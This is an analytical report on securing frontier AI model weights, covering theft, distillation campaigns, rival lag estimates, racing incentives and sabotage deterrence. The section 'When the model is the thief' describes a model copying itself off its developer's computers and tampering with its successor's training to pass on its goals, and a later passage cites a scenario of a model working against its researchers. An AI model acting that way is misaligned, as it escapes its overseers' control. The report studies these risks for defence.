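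The risk of tampering gives people a reason to want security even if they think theft makes little difference. A rival about to match Larkfield's model has little to gain from stealing it, but could still gain from tampering with it. Preventing tampering takes different work from preventing theft. Larkfield would have to check where its training data came from, sign each saved version of the weights so that nobody could swap in another, and test the finished model for hidden behaviour.

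### When the model is the thief

A model might also copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, which security researchers call self-exfiltration. The weights are just as large whether a spy or the model sends them, so caps on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access, and alarms on unusual transfers hinder both. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to protect those models from theft, and that the Code of Practice, which details this duty, also covers self-exfiltration.

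A model that writes a lab's code and helps run its servers already has the access that a human thief would have to gain, and it may even have helped build the systems meant to detect intruders. Few labs would give an unvetted contractor as much access as they give their own models. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked studying how an AI might attack the computers hosting it among the ten most cost-effective things the field could do. A misaligned model wouldn't necessarily have to leave the lab's computers to do harm. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that it might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent.

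People who think alignment is hard have a reason to want strong security even if no human tries to steal a model. Those who think it is easy will give that reason little weight, but they lose little if labs act on it, because they want most of the same barriers to keep people out.

### If only the best thieves get through

No lab can yet keep out a top state, so much of the practical case depends on the value of partial security. Karnofsky argued that even a state that succeeds may have to spend more months and more money on the theft, and by then the lab may have a better model. How much this delay helps depends on what the lab does with the time. He also argued that the state may run a greater risk of being caught, which matters if other countries would punish it.

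Some advocates go further and argue that reducing the number of thieves who can steal a model is robustly good, even if the best state agencies still can. They reason that leading agencies don't want terrorists to have the model either. An agency that stole it would probably try to guard its copy and might at most share it with allies, whereas a model that any criminal gang can steal may end up with anyone.

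One objection is that stopping gangs but not states seems to get the priorities backwards, because states are the most dangerous thieves. A state has the computers to run millions of copies of a model, and the army and police to put them to use.

But the state would have had the model anyway. Let pᵢ be the chance that thief i obtains the model and hᵢ the harm to be expected if it does. As long as the thieves don't affect one another, the total expected harm is

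p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

Suppose one state has a 50% chance of a successful theft that would cause a harm of 50, and ten lesser thieves each have a 20% chance of one that would cause a harm of 10. The state contributes 25 to the expected harm and the others contribute 20 between them, for a total of 45. If better security leaves the state's chances unchanged but cuts each of the others' to 2%, the total falls to 27, a reduction of two-fifths.

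The objection succeeds only if locking out the other thieves makes the state more dangerous, raising its harm in this example from 50 to more than 86. That could happen if some of the lesser thieves were smaller countries that would have used their copies to defend themselves against the state. It seems unlikely if they were criminals and terrorists, whose copies protect nobody. The state also wouldn't be the only holder, because the lab and its government would still have the original.

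The advocates' assumption that agencies guard what they steal is less certain. Ladish noted that intruders have broken into even the NSA, and a second copy gives less capable thieves another target. Security at the lab still protects one of the two copies, but it achieves less than the lab's level of protection would suggest.

Stronger security is therefore robustly good in its direct effect on theft, provided that the thieves it stops would have done more harm than good with the model. That conclusion doesn't yet include what the security costs or how labs and states react to it. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on what one fears most. Partial security, which leaves only a few governments able to steal the model, helps a lot if the main fear is a bioweapon. It helps much less if the main fear is a dictatorship that uses AI to make its rule permanent, because the dictatorship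 most likely to steal the model is one of those few governments.

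## How much does a stolen model add when rivals can copy or catch up?

A theft causes only the harm that the thief could not have done without it. A rival lab trains its own models, and a criminal gang can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Keeping Larkfield's model from them therefore prevents only part of the harm they could do with it. That part may be small if they would soon have had an equally good model anyway.

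### Counting only the difference

The counterfactual harm from a theft depends on how much more the thief can do with the stolen model than without it, how long that advantage lasts, and how many computers the thief has to run the model.

Suppose a rival's models are seven months behind Larkfield's. The rival will match Larkfield's newest model on its own seven months after Larkfield finishes it. If it instead steals the weights and has them running after two months, the theft gains it five months.

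What five months are worth depends on how fast AI is improving. METR tracks this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Five months of progress therefore multiplies the horizon by

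2^(5/3.6) ≈ 2.6.

The best public models in November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours. If Larkfield's model also has a 27-hour horizon, the rival's own best model has a horizon of about ten hours on the day the stolen one starts running.

The factor of 2.6 is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. One plausible kind of error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The calculation uses only the doubling time, so the factor stays between about 2.4 and 2.9.

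The advantage then shrinks, because the rival's own models keep improving while the stolen one stays as it was. Let L be the rival's lag in months, D the delay before the stolen model is running, and t the time since Larkfield finished it. At time t the stolen model is L − t months better than the rival's own best, and at t = L it is no better at all. Adding up the gap from D to L, and multiplying by the thief's computing power K relative to some standard, gives

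total advantage = K × (L − D)² / 2,

or nothing if D is longer than L. With K set to 1, the result varies like this:

| Rival's lag (L) | Delay before use (D) | Head start | Time horizon multiplied by | Total advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7 months | 5 months | 2 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7 months | 2 months | 5 months | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| 8 months | 2 months | 6 months | 3.2 | 18 |
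| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 6.9 | 50 |

Because the total advantage from a theft grows with the square of the head start, delaying a theft can be nearly as good as preventing it. If better security makes the rival take five months instead of two, the theft still succeeds, but the total advantage falls by more than four-fifths. This strengthens Karnofsky's argument that security is useful even against a state that eventually breaches it.

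Computing power has a simpler effect, because a rival with a tenth of the computers can run a tenth as many copies of the model and get a tenth of the work out of them. This reasoning applies to harms that take a lot of labour, like hacking thousands of companies, but not to harms that need only one good answer, such as a missing step in making a pathogen. A terrorist group might need only a single rented server to find that step.

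### One theft or many

A rival that can steal every new Larkfield model within two months stays two months behind instead of seven for as long as the thefts continue. An advantage of about five months, held for 12 months, adds up to 60, compared with 12.5 for a single theft. (Larkfield releases models in jumps, so the real gap would go up and down.) An intruder who stays in Larkfield's network is therefore much more dangerous than one who steals one model and leaves, and Larkfield has good reason to keep looking for intruders after it has lost a model.

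The advantage from even a single theft may last longer than the formula implies. The thief can train the stolen model further, starting from a better model than it could have built. It can also use the stolen model to generate training data for its next one, and the developer can't cut off its access. If the stolen model is good at AI research, it may also help the rival improve its own models faster. All this requires computers and engineers, so it applies to a rival lab but hardly at all to a criminal gang.

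### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from Larkfield's model without breaking in. It can use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

1. The student's developer gets access to the teacher, often by paying like any other customer.
2. It sends the teacher many thousands of prompts about the ability it wants, such as repairing faulty code.
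3. It records the answers, including the teacher's reasoning where it can get it.
4. It throws out poor answers, for example code that fails its tests.
5. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the answers that remain.

In the last step, if xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ the teacher's answer to it, the developer changes the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

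where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would give that answer to that prompt. The sum is large when the student finds the teacher's answers surprising and falls as it comes to imitate them. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Toner (2026), in testimony for a US Senate committee, pointed out that the big companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about developers who distil somebody else's model against its owner's terms.

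Distillation leaves out much that theft would provide. A rival that distils a model gets examples of its behaviour but not its weights, and the student model learns best what the rival thought to ask about. The rival also sees only the finished product, which refuses dangerous requests. A thief inside the lab might also find the base model, which has been trained on huge amounts of text but not yet taught to refuse anything. And outsiders cannot distil a model that Larkfield never lets them use.

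In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The developers bought access from resellers, who spread requests over networks of accounts (more than 20,000 at once in one case) and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies partly from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

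These numbers are small for a training run, though large for a customer. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, whereas developers train base models on trillions. That much data could improve a model's coding or use of tools but could not replace the basic training. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, so Claude's answers alone can hardly explain how good DeepSeek's models are.

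DeepSeek may have trained on other models' answers too. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about six Chinese firms: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies found that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies advised American labs to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Altered answers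 could make the copied model worse, but honest customers whom a lab wrongly suspects would get them too.

China rejects such accusations. Its embassy called a similar White House memorandum in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The three firms in Anthropic's account had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered it. Anthropic has its own interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and used its findings to argue for tighter limits on selling them chips. But the agencies' advisory is consistent with Anthropic's account, and the company's evidence is specific enough that the campaigns very likely took place.

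It is less clear how much the campaigns helped. The April memorandum said that distillers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees attributes much of China's apparent progress to extraction from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

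If the chairs are right, the argument that rivals will catch up anyway is weaker than it looks, because rivals are catching up partly by querying American labs' models. A lab that stopped those queries would leave rivals further behind and make its weights more worth stealing, so it should improve its weight security at the same time.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far rivals lag behind the leading models range from two to ten months. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months.

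CAISI's method resembles the marking of a school exam in which pupils answer different numbers of hard and easy questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. By this estimate, the odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

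Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a private set in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't easily tune it to tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private tests, at eight to ten months compared with four to six on public ones. Since a thief wants a model for real work, the private tests are probably the better guide.

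With a two-month delay, a theft is worth nine times as much in total to a rival eight months behind as to one four months behind.

The gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier has been closing for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That result comes from 70 narrow tests. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap is somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

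A joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July showed that a lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in cyber capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

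By September another Chinese model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, could turn software flaws into working attacks without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it shared this ability with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and withheld from general release. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

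The House chairs concluded that nobody can still assume that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a gap of five months, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The followers were about as far behind as before, but a model six months behind the best had become dangerous. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in September and October, attacks that perfect security at every American lab would not have prevented.

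Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 also shows that even a five-month lead can be very important for the people who have to repair vulnerable software. While Mythos Preview was available only to selected defenders, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A criminal who stole Mythos Preview's weights in May could have looked for the same vulnerabilities before anyone had repaired them. By October, the same theft would have given the criminal little that GLM-5.3 didn't already offer for free.

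Followers do not need to repeat everything the leader did. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. According to the company, all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer tunes the base model. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. CAISI (2026) had judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a six-month-old American model.

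Followers also seem to need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times higher. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error.

Many customers are content with a model that is some months behind the best available. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the House investigators it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committee chairs consider this dependence dangerous,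 while Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven.

These companies could afford the best American models and often chose something else. A stolen frontier model would therefore be worth little more than a free one for customer service, and probably for much routine fraud. Its extra value comes from tasks that only the newest models can do.

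### Weights or know-how

Stolen weights give the thief one usable model, whose large advantage fades, while stolen insights give a smaller but longer-lasting advantage because they help the thief build more models. Suppose an insight would put each of a rival's later models two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the rival would have discovered it independently after 18 months. The total advantage is 2 × 18 = 36, nearly three times that of the single stolen model with its five-month head start. Both numbers are invented, and the total depends heavily on how soon the rival would have had the insight anyway. If the lab publishes the idea after three months, or the rival could have worked it out from the product by then, the total is only 6.

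Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stealing insights could "compress years of AI progress". At the pace of improvement between 2012 and 2023, a rival that obtained two years' worth of algorithmic improvements at once could train as if it had about eight times as much computing power. Few thefts would yield so much, since the rival will already have found many of the same improvements.

Labs behave as if their know-how were valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies can have other motives for secrecy, but this explanation is at least consistent with such insights being valuable to competitors.

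Whether a rival should prefer to steal weights or know-how depends on why it is behind. If it lacks know-how, it will fall behind again as soon as the stolen model is out of date. If it lacks chips, weights are more useful, because they contain the result of a training run that it couldn't carry out itself. Running a model takes much less computing than training one. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-5 would be enough to produce about 330 trillion tokens. A country that could never spare that much computing for a single training run could still use a stolen model on a large scale.

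Chinese developers appear to lack chips more than ideas. They come close to American models with a fraction of the computing power, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. An insight that doubled training efficiency would still help them as much as doubling the chips they use for training. But the evidence gives no reason to think that American labs have many methods that nobody in China could work out. Some of the Chinese developers' efficiency may come from distillation, in which case their know-how is less impressive than it seems.

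### The thefts that matter most

Theft adds least when a thief with few computers takes a model that has been on sale for months. If open-weight models will match the model four months after it was finished, and the thief has a stolen copy running after three, the thief gains one month. The stolen copy lacks safeguards, but the tests of GLM-5.3 showed that the open-weight model in effect lacks them too. A lab that spends heavily to prevent this theft is mostly protecting its revenue.

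A stolen model adds most when the thief is a state with plenty of computers and the lab has not yet released the model. Published estimates measure the lag from one release to another, so they omit the time a lab spends using a model before releasing it. Suppose Larkfield uses a new model internally for three months and rivals match it seven months after release, making their real lag ten months. A rival that steals the model after two months of internal use gains eight months, which multiplies its time horizon by 4.7 and gives a total advantage of 32. If Larkfield never releases the model (a choice that would also affect who holds power), rivals cannot distil it and the lag could be longer.

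Faster progress has a similar effect. If AI takes over so much AI research that time horizons double every two months, a model five months ahead will have a time horizon 5.7 times as long, instead of 2.6 times. People who expect such an acceleration soon have a strong reason to protect the weights of internal models, even if they think theft of today's public models matters little. Someone who expects slower progress, with followers always a few months behind, should expect less from security, because it would mostly delay the spread of a dangerous ability instead of preventing it. The benefit would then depend on whether anyone uses the delay to prepare.

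But the free alternatives may not last. The House chairs note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, gangs and small states that can't train models would have to rely on older ones, and a stolen frontier model would be worth more to them than it is now.

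## Does security buy time for care, or reward racing?

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can spend a few months testing its next model, or repairing one that behaves badly, and still finish first. If a rival steals the model, the developer loses that spare time. Many people who worry about an AI race want better security for this reason. Others doubt that it would help, because a lead that nobody can steal is worth more, which gives developers more reason to race for it.

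### Will the leader slow down?

Aschenbrenner argues that security can buy time during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. He thinks a country with a lead of one or two years could take an extra six months for alignment research in the middle of the explosion, or put its new systems to work on defence first. If the lead were only one or two months, it would have to rush. He most fears that, just before the explosion, someone will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, because even a country that had been far behind could then start an explosion of its own.

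*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes such a case. Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American company's model early in 2027. Later that year, when the Chinese project is only about two months behind, the company's researchers find signs that a newer model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep going. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the scenario to illustrate how racing uses up the margin for safety. But the scenario has two endings, one in which the committee keeps going and one in which it slows down. Both start from the same two-month lead, so even in this scenario the size of the lead doesn't determine how the leader uses it.

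The argument that security buys time for care depends on the leading lab slowing down. If security preserves five extra months of lead and the lab would use a fifth of any lead for safety, the gain is one month of extra care, but there is no such gain if the lab would use all five months to get further ahead.

Companies have sometimes used a lead this way. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In 2026, it released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Both cases show a company delaying a release, but neither shows it slowing the training of its next model, which Aschenbrenner's six months would require.

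In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the call, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. That is encouraging, but a company's support for a collective slowdown doesn't show that it would use a lead to slow down on its own.

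The companies' written safety policies commit them to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most use phrases like "may consider" for big steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Several measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, so a lab could justify continuing by pointing to a less careful rival. Officials may be no more cautious than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

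Security also doesn't protect a lab's lead over competitors who can build similar models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tend to release models of similar ability within months of one another, without needing to steal anything. If Larkfield keeps Chinese spies out but has an American competitor six weeks behind, it still has only six weeks. Security therefore preserves much time for care only if a lab is well ahead of the whole field.

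### The size of the prize

Jordan's argument for the other side can be written as a product:

expected prize = chance of winning × chance of keeping the result × value of the result.

Security raises the second factor. Suppose two developers compete for something worth $400 billion, each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending, and a theft would make the result worthless. If k is the chance that nobody steals it, a developer that spends x billion against a rival's y expects to gain

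400k × x / (x + y) − x.

When both spend optimally, each spends a quarter of k × $400 billion. Moving from weak security (k = 0.3) to strong security (k = 0.8) therefore raises each side's spending on the race from $30 billion to $80 billion.

The likeliest answer to Jordan's puzzle, why investors pour money in although security is weak, is that theft doesn't make a model worthless to its owner. OpenAI would still have its customers and data centres after a foreign agency copied its weights, and the agency could hardly open a rival service in California. If the owner keeps 80% of the value after a theft and the thief takes none of its customers, the same improvement in security raises each developer's spending only from $86 billion to $96 billion. He was also puzzled that anyone pays to build models and then publishes the weights, and the same explanation helps there, because some developers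 evidently expect a return without having the model to themselves. (Investors may also just not think about theft, in which case stronger security wouldn't make them spend more either.)

By contrast, a state that wants superiority over a rival loses it if the rival gets a copy, so security has its full effect on what winning is worth. Jordan's argument is therefore weak for companies that sell subscriptions and much stronger for governments that expect AI to decide who dominates whom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts the chance of losing a lead to theft among the things that lower the payoff from racing, but allows that AI might help developers stop cyberattacks reliably. If it did, governments would have one less reason not to race.

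Still, spending more on AI isn't the same as being careless with it, and easy theft also encourages haste. A government that expects spies to steal its model within two months has a strong reason to use it at once. Jordan also suggested that companies in an obviously insecure world might decide not to build a dangerous model because they could see that others would misuse it. Labs haven't shown that restraint so far. Anthropic built Mythos 5 while conceding that it couldn't keep the most capable states out.

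### What a lead does to caution

Researchers have built formal models of such races, which help show when a secure lead makes the leader more careful. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when nobody minds who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

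Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second best by Δ. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e,

up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful than this, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake.

Both sides of the argument about security fit into this formula. Theft shrinks Δ, so the leader takes fewer precautions, as Aschenbrenner fears. But security could also raise e, because losing is worse when the loser can't steal the result. Security makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than the enmity. In the earlier example of repeated theft, stopping the thefts widens the lead from two months to seven, which multiplies Δ by 3.5 if capability grows steadily. Since e can't exceed 1, it could grow by that much only if it started below about 0.29, meaning that the rivals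 had hardly minded losing. That doesn't describe the United States and China well, so in this model security would clearly make the leader more careful.

Adding teams can also make a race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Security that keeps thieves from becoming serious competitors therefore makes such a race safer.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The teams' capabilities are fixed in advance, so a bigger prize can't attract more spending. The leader also understands the danger perfectly and uses whatever slack it has to improve safety, but the companies' record leaves that last assumption in doubt.

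Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a larger lead raises the risk between bitter enemies. Presumably a capable state that dreads the leader's victory will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or isn't very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so keeping it behind is safer. The result for bitter enemies suggests that a secure lead can look safer to the side that has it than it is, though letting such an enemy catch up through theft would still be a strange policy.

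### Hiding progress

What rivals know about each other's progress affects the race separately from what they can steal. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, and their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Assumptions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability matters a lot, enmity is total (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
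| Capability matters less, enmity is moderate (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but a lab can hardly choose not to know its own abilities, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is usually a strong one. When everyone knows everything, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. Secrecy is therefore safer in the first row, but openness is safer in the second, because a team that can see it is far ahead need not cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which the model leaves out.

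Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption. Research involves luck, so in their model the state with the higher score usually wins but doesn't always. If kᵢ is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m is 2 and about 65% when m is 6. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is the safer condition below m = 6 and private knowledge the safer one above it. So the earlier warning about too much information holds only for races in which small leads nearly settle the outcome.

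The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public. It showed the Americans that they were only slightly behind, and it set off a race that secrecy might have avoided. Four or five hand-picked episodes can't test a theory, and building up missiles is different from racing to invent something, but the missile case does show how a false belief about being behind can drive a race.

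Emery-Xu and colleagues treat unstoppable espionage as one way capabilities become public. A lab that keeps spies out therefore also keeps rivals from learning what its models can do, unless it publishes that information, which it can do without releasing the weights. Whether it should publish depends on how decisive a small lead is. An essay in Lawfare argues that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line and offers only minimal rewards for a temporary lead. If so, openness about capabilities is the safer choice. But if AI takes over AI research and a lead of weeks turns into dominance, two countries that are nearly level might be safer not knowing how close they are.

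Fudenberg and Koh also model a race with no finish line. Two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Once the better AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and an all-out race can't last. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing will race from the start too, even though slowing down would lower its payoff by only about 1.5%, from 0.3448 to 0.3396 in units of its initial profit.

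Concealment makes this worse, because a firm that can hide a new model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. With the same profit figures and a constant risk of similar size, under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, racing in the open is worth 0.34, keeping to the safe pace together is worth 0.40, and racing without ever being detected is worth 0.42. The two firms can then keep to the safe pace only if they see each other's internal models soon enough.

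This is an argument against keeping capabilities secret, but not against guarding the weights. The danger is that racing encourages both. Governments that see themselves in a race are likely to classify what they know, and a lab that is already guarding its weights for good reasons may find it easiest to tell outsiders nothing.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think that vulnerable AI projects keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would fear domination by a rival with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would therefore disable the rival's project before it succeeded, by hacking it or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after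 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM works only while states can observe and sabotage one another's AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible partly because most labs have lax security, data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and chip supplies are fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues compare hardened AI projects to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 so that each would remain exposed to the other's missiles. They consider it implausible that a company could secure itself against a superpower, and think trying would make escalation more likely.

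The danger would be greatest while the defences were going up. Suppose Beijing believes it has an 80% chance of disabling an American project now, but only a 30% chance once the project moves into a bunker next year. If it is willing to attack at all, it would do better to attack this year. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A defender of MAIM, commenting on a critical essay, called theft arguably a form of sabotage in itself, because it narrows the gap between states. On this view, a state that can steal its rivals' models has less reason to attack them.

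In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A state may also be unable to see how far its rival has got, a point that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also makes. Sabotage might fail, since the victim can rebuild or move the work elsewhere, and it might start a war. Wildeford and Delaney write that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing might prefer risking American dominance to risking retaliation.

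Another criticism, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow a determined state by forcing it to spend on defences, and can steer it away from the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research. They add that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it hardened its project and refused all transparency. That inference seems too quick, because a state might harden a data centre out of fear of terrorists, or of the sabotage its rivals are threatening.

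Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, partly because China could steal the model. This suggests that theft could be stabilising, since good security would help create the large gap that MAIM is supposed to deter. They mention an opposing strategy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers that the two sides rely on mutual restraint and resilience rather than threats of preventive attack.

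The effect of stronger security at the labs depends largely on which protections they use. A cap on outgoing data can keep someone from stealing the weights but can't stop someone from cutting a data centre's power, so a lab can guard its weights well and remain open to sabotage. Protection against theft overlaps more with protection against spying, because an intruder who can't get in to copy a file also can't get in to see how the work is going or to break something. Published test results could replace some of what spies would have learned.

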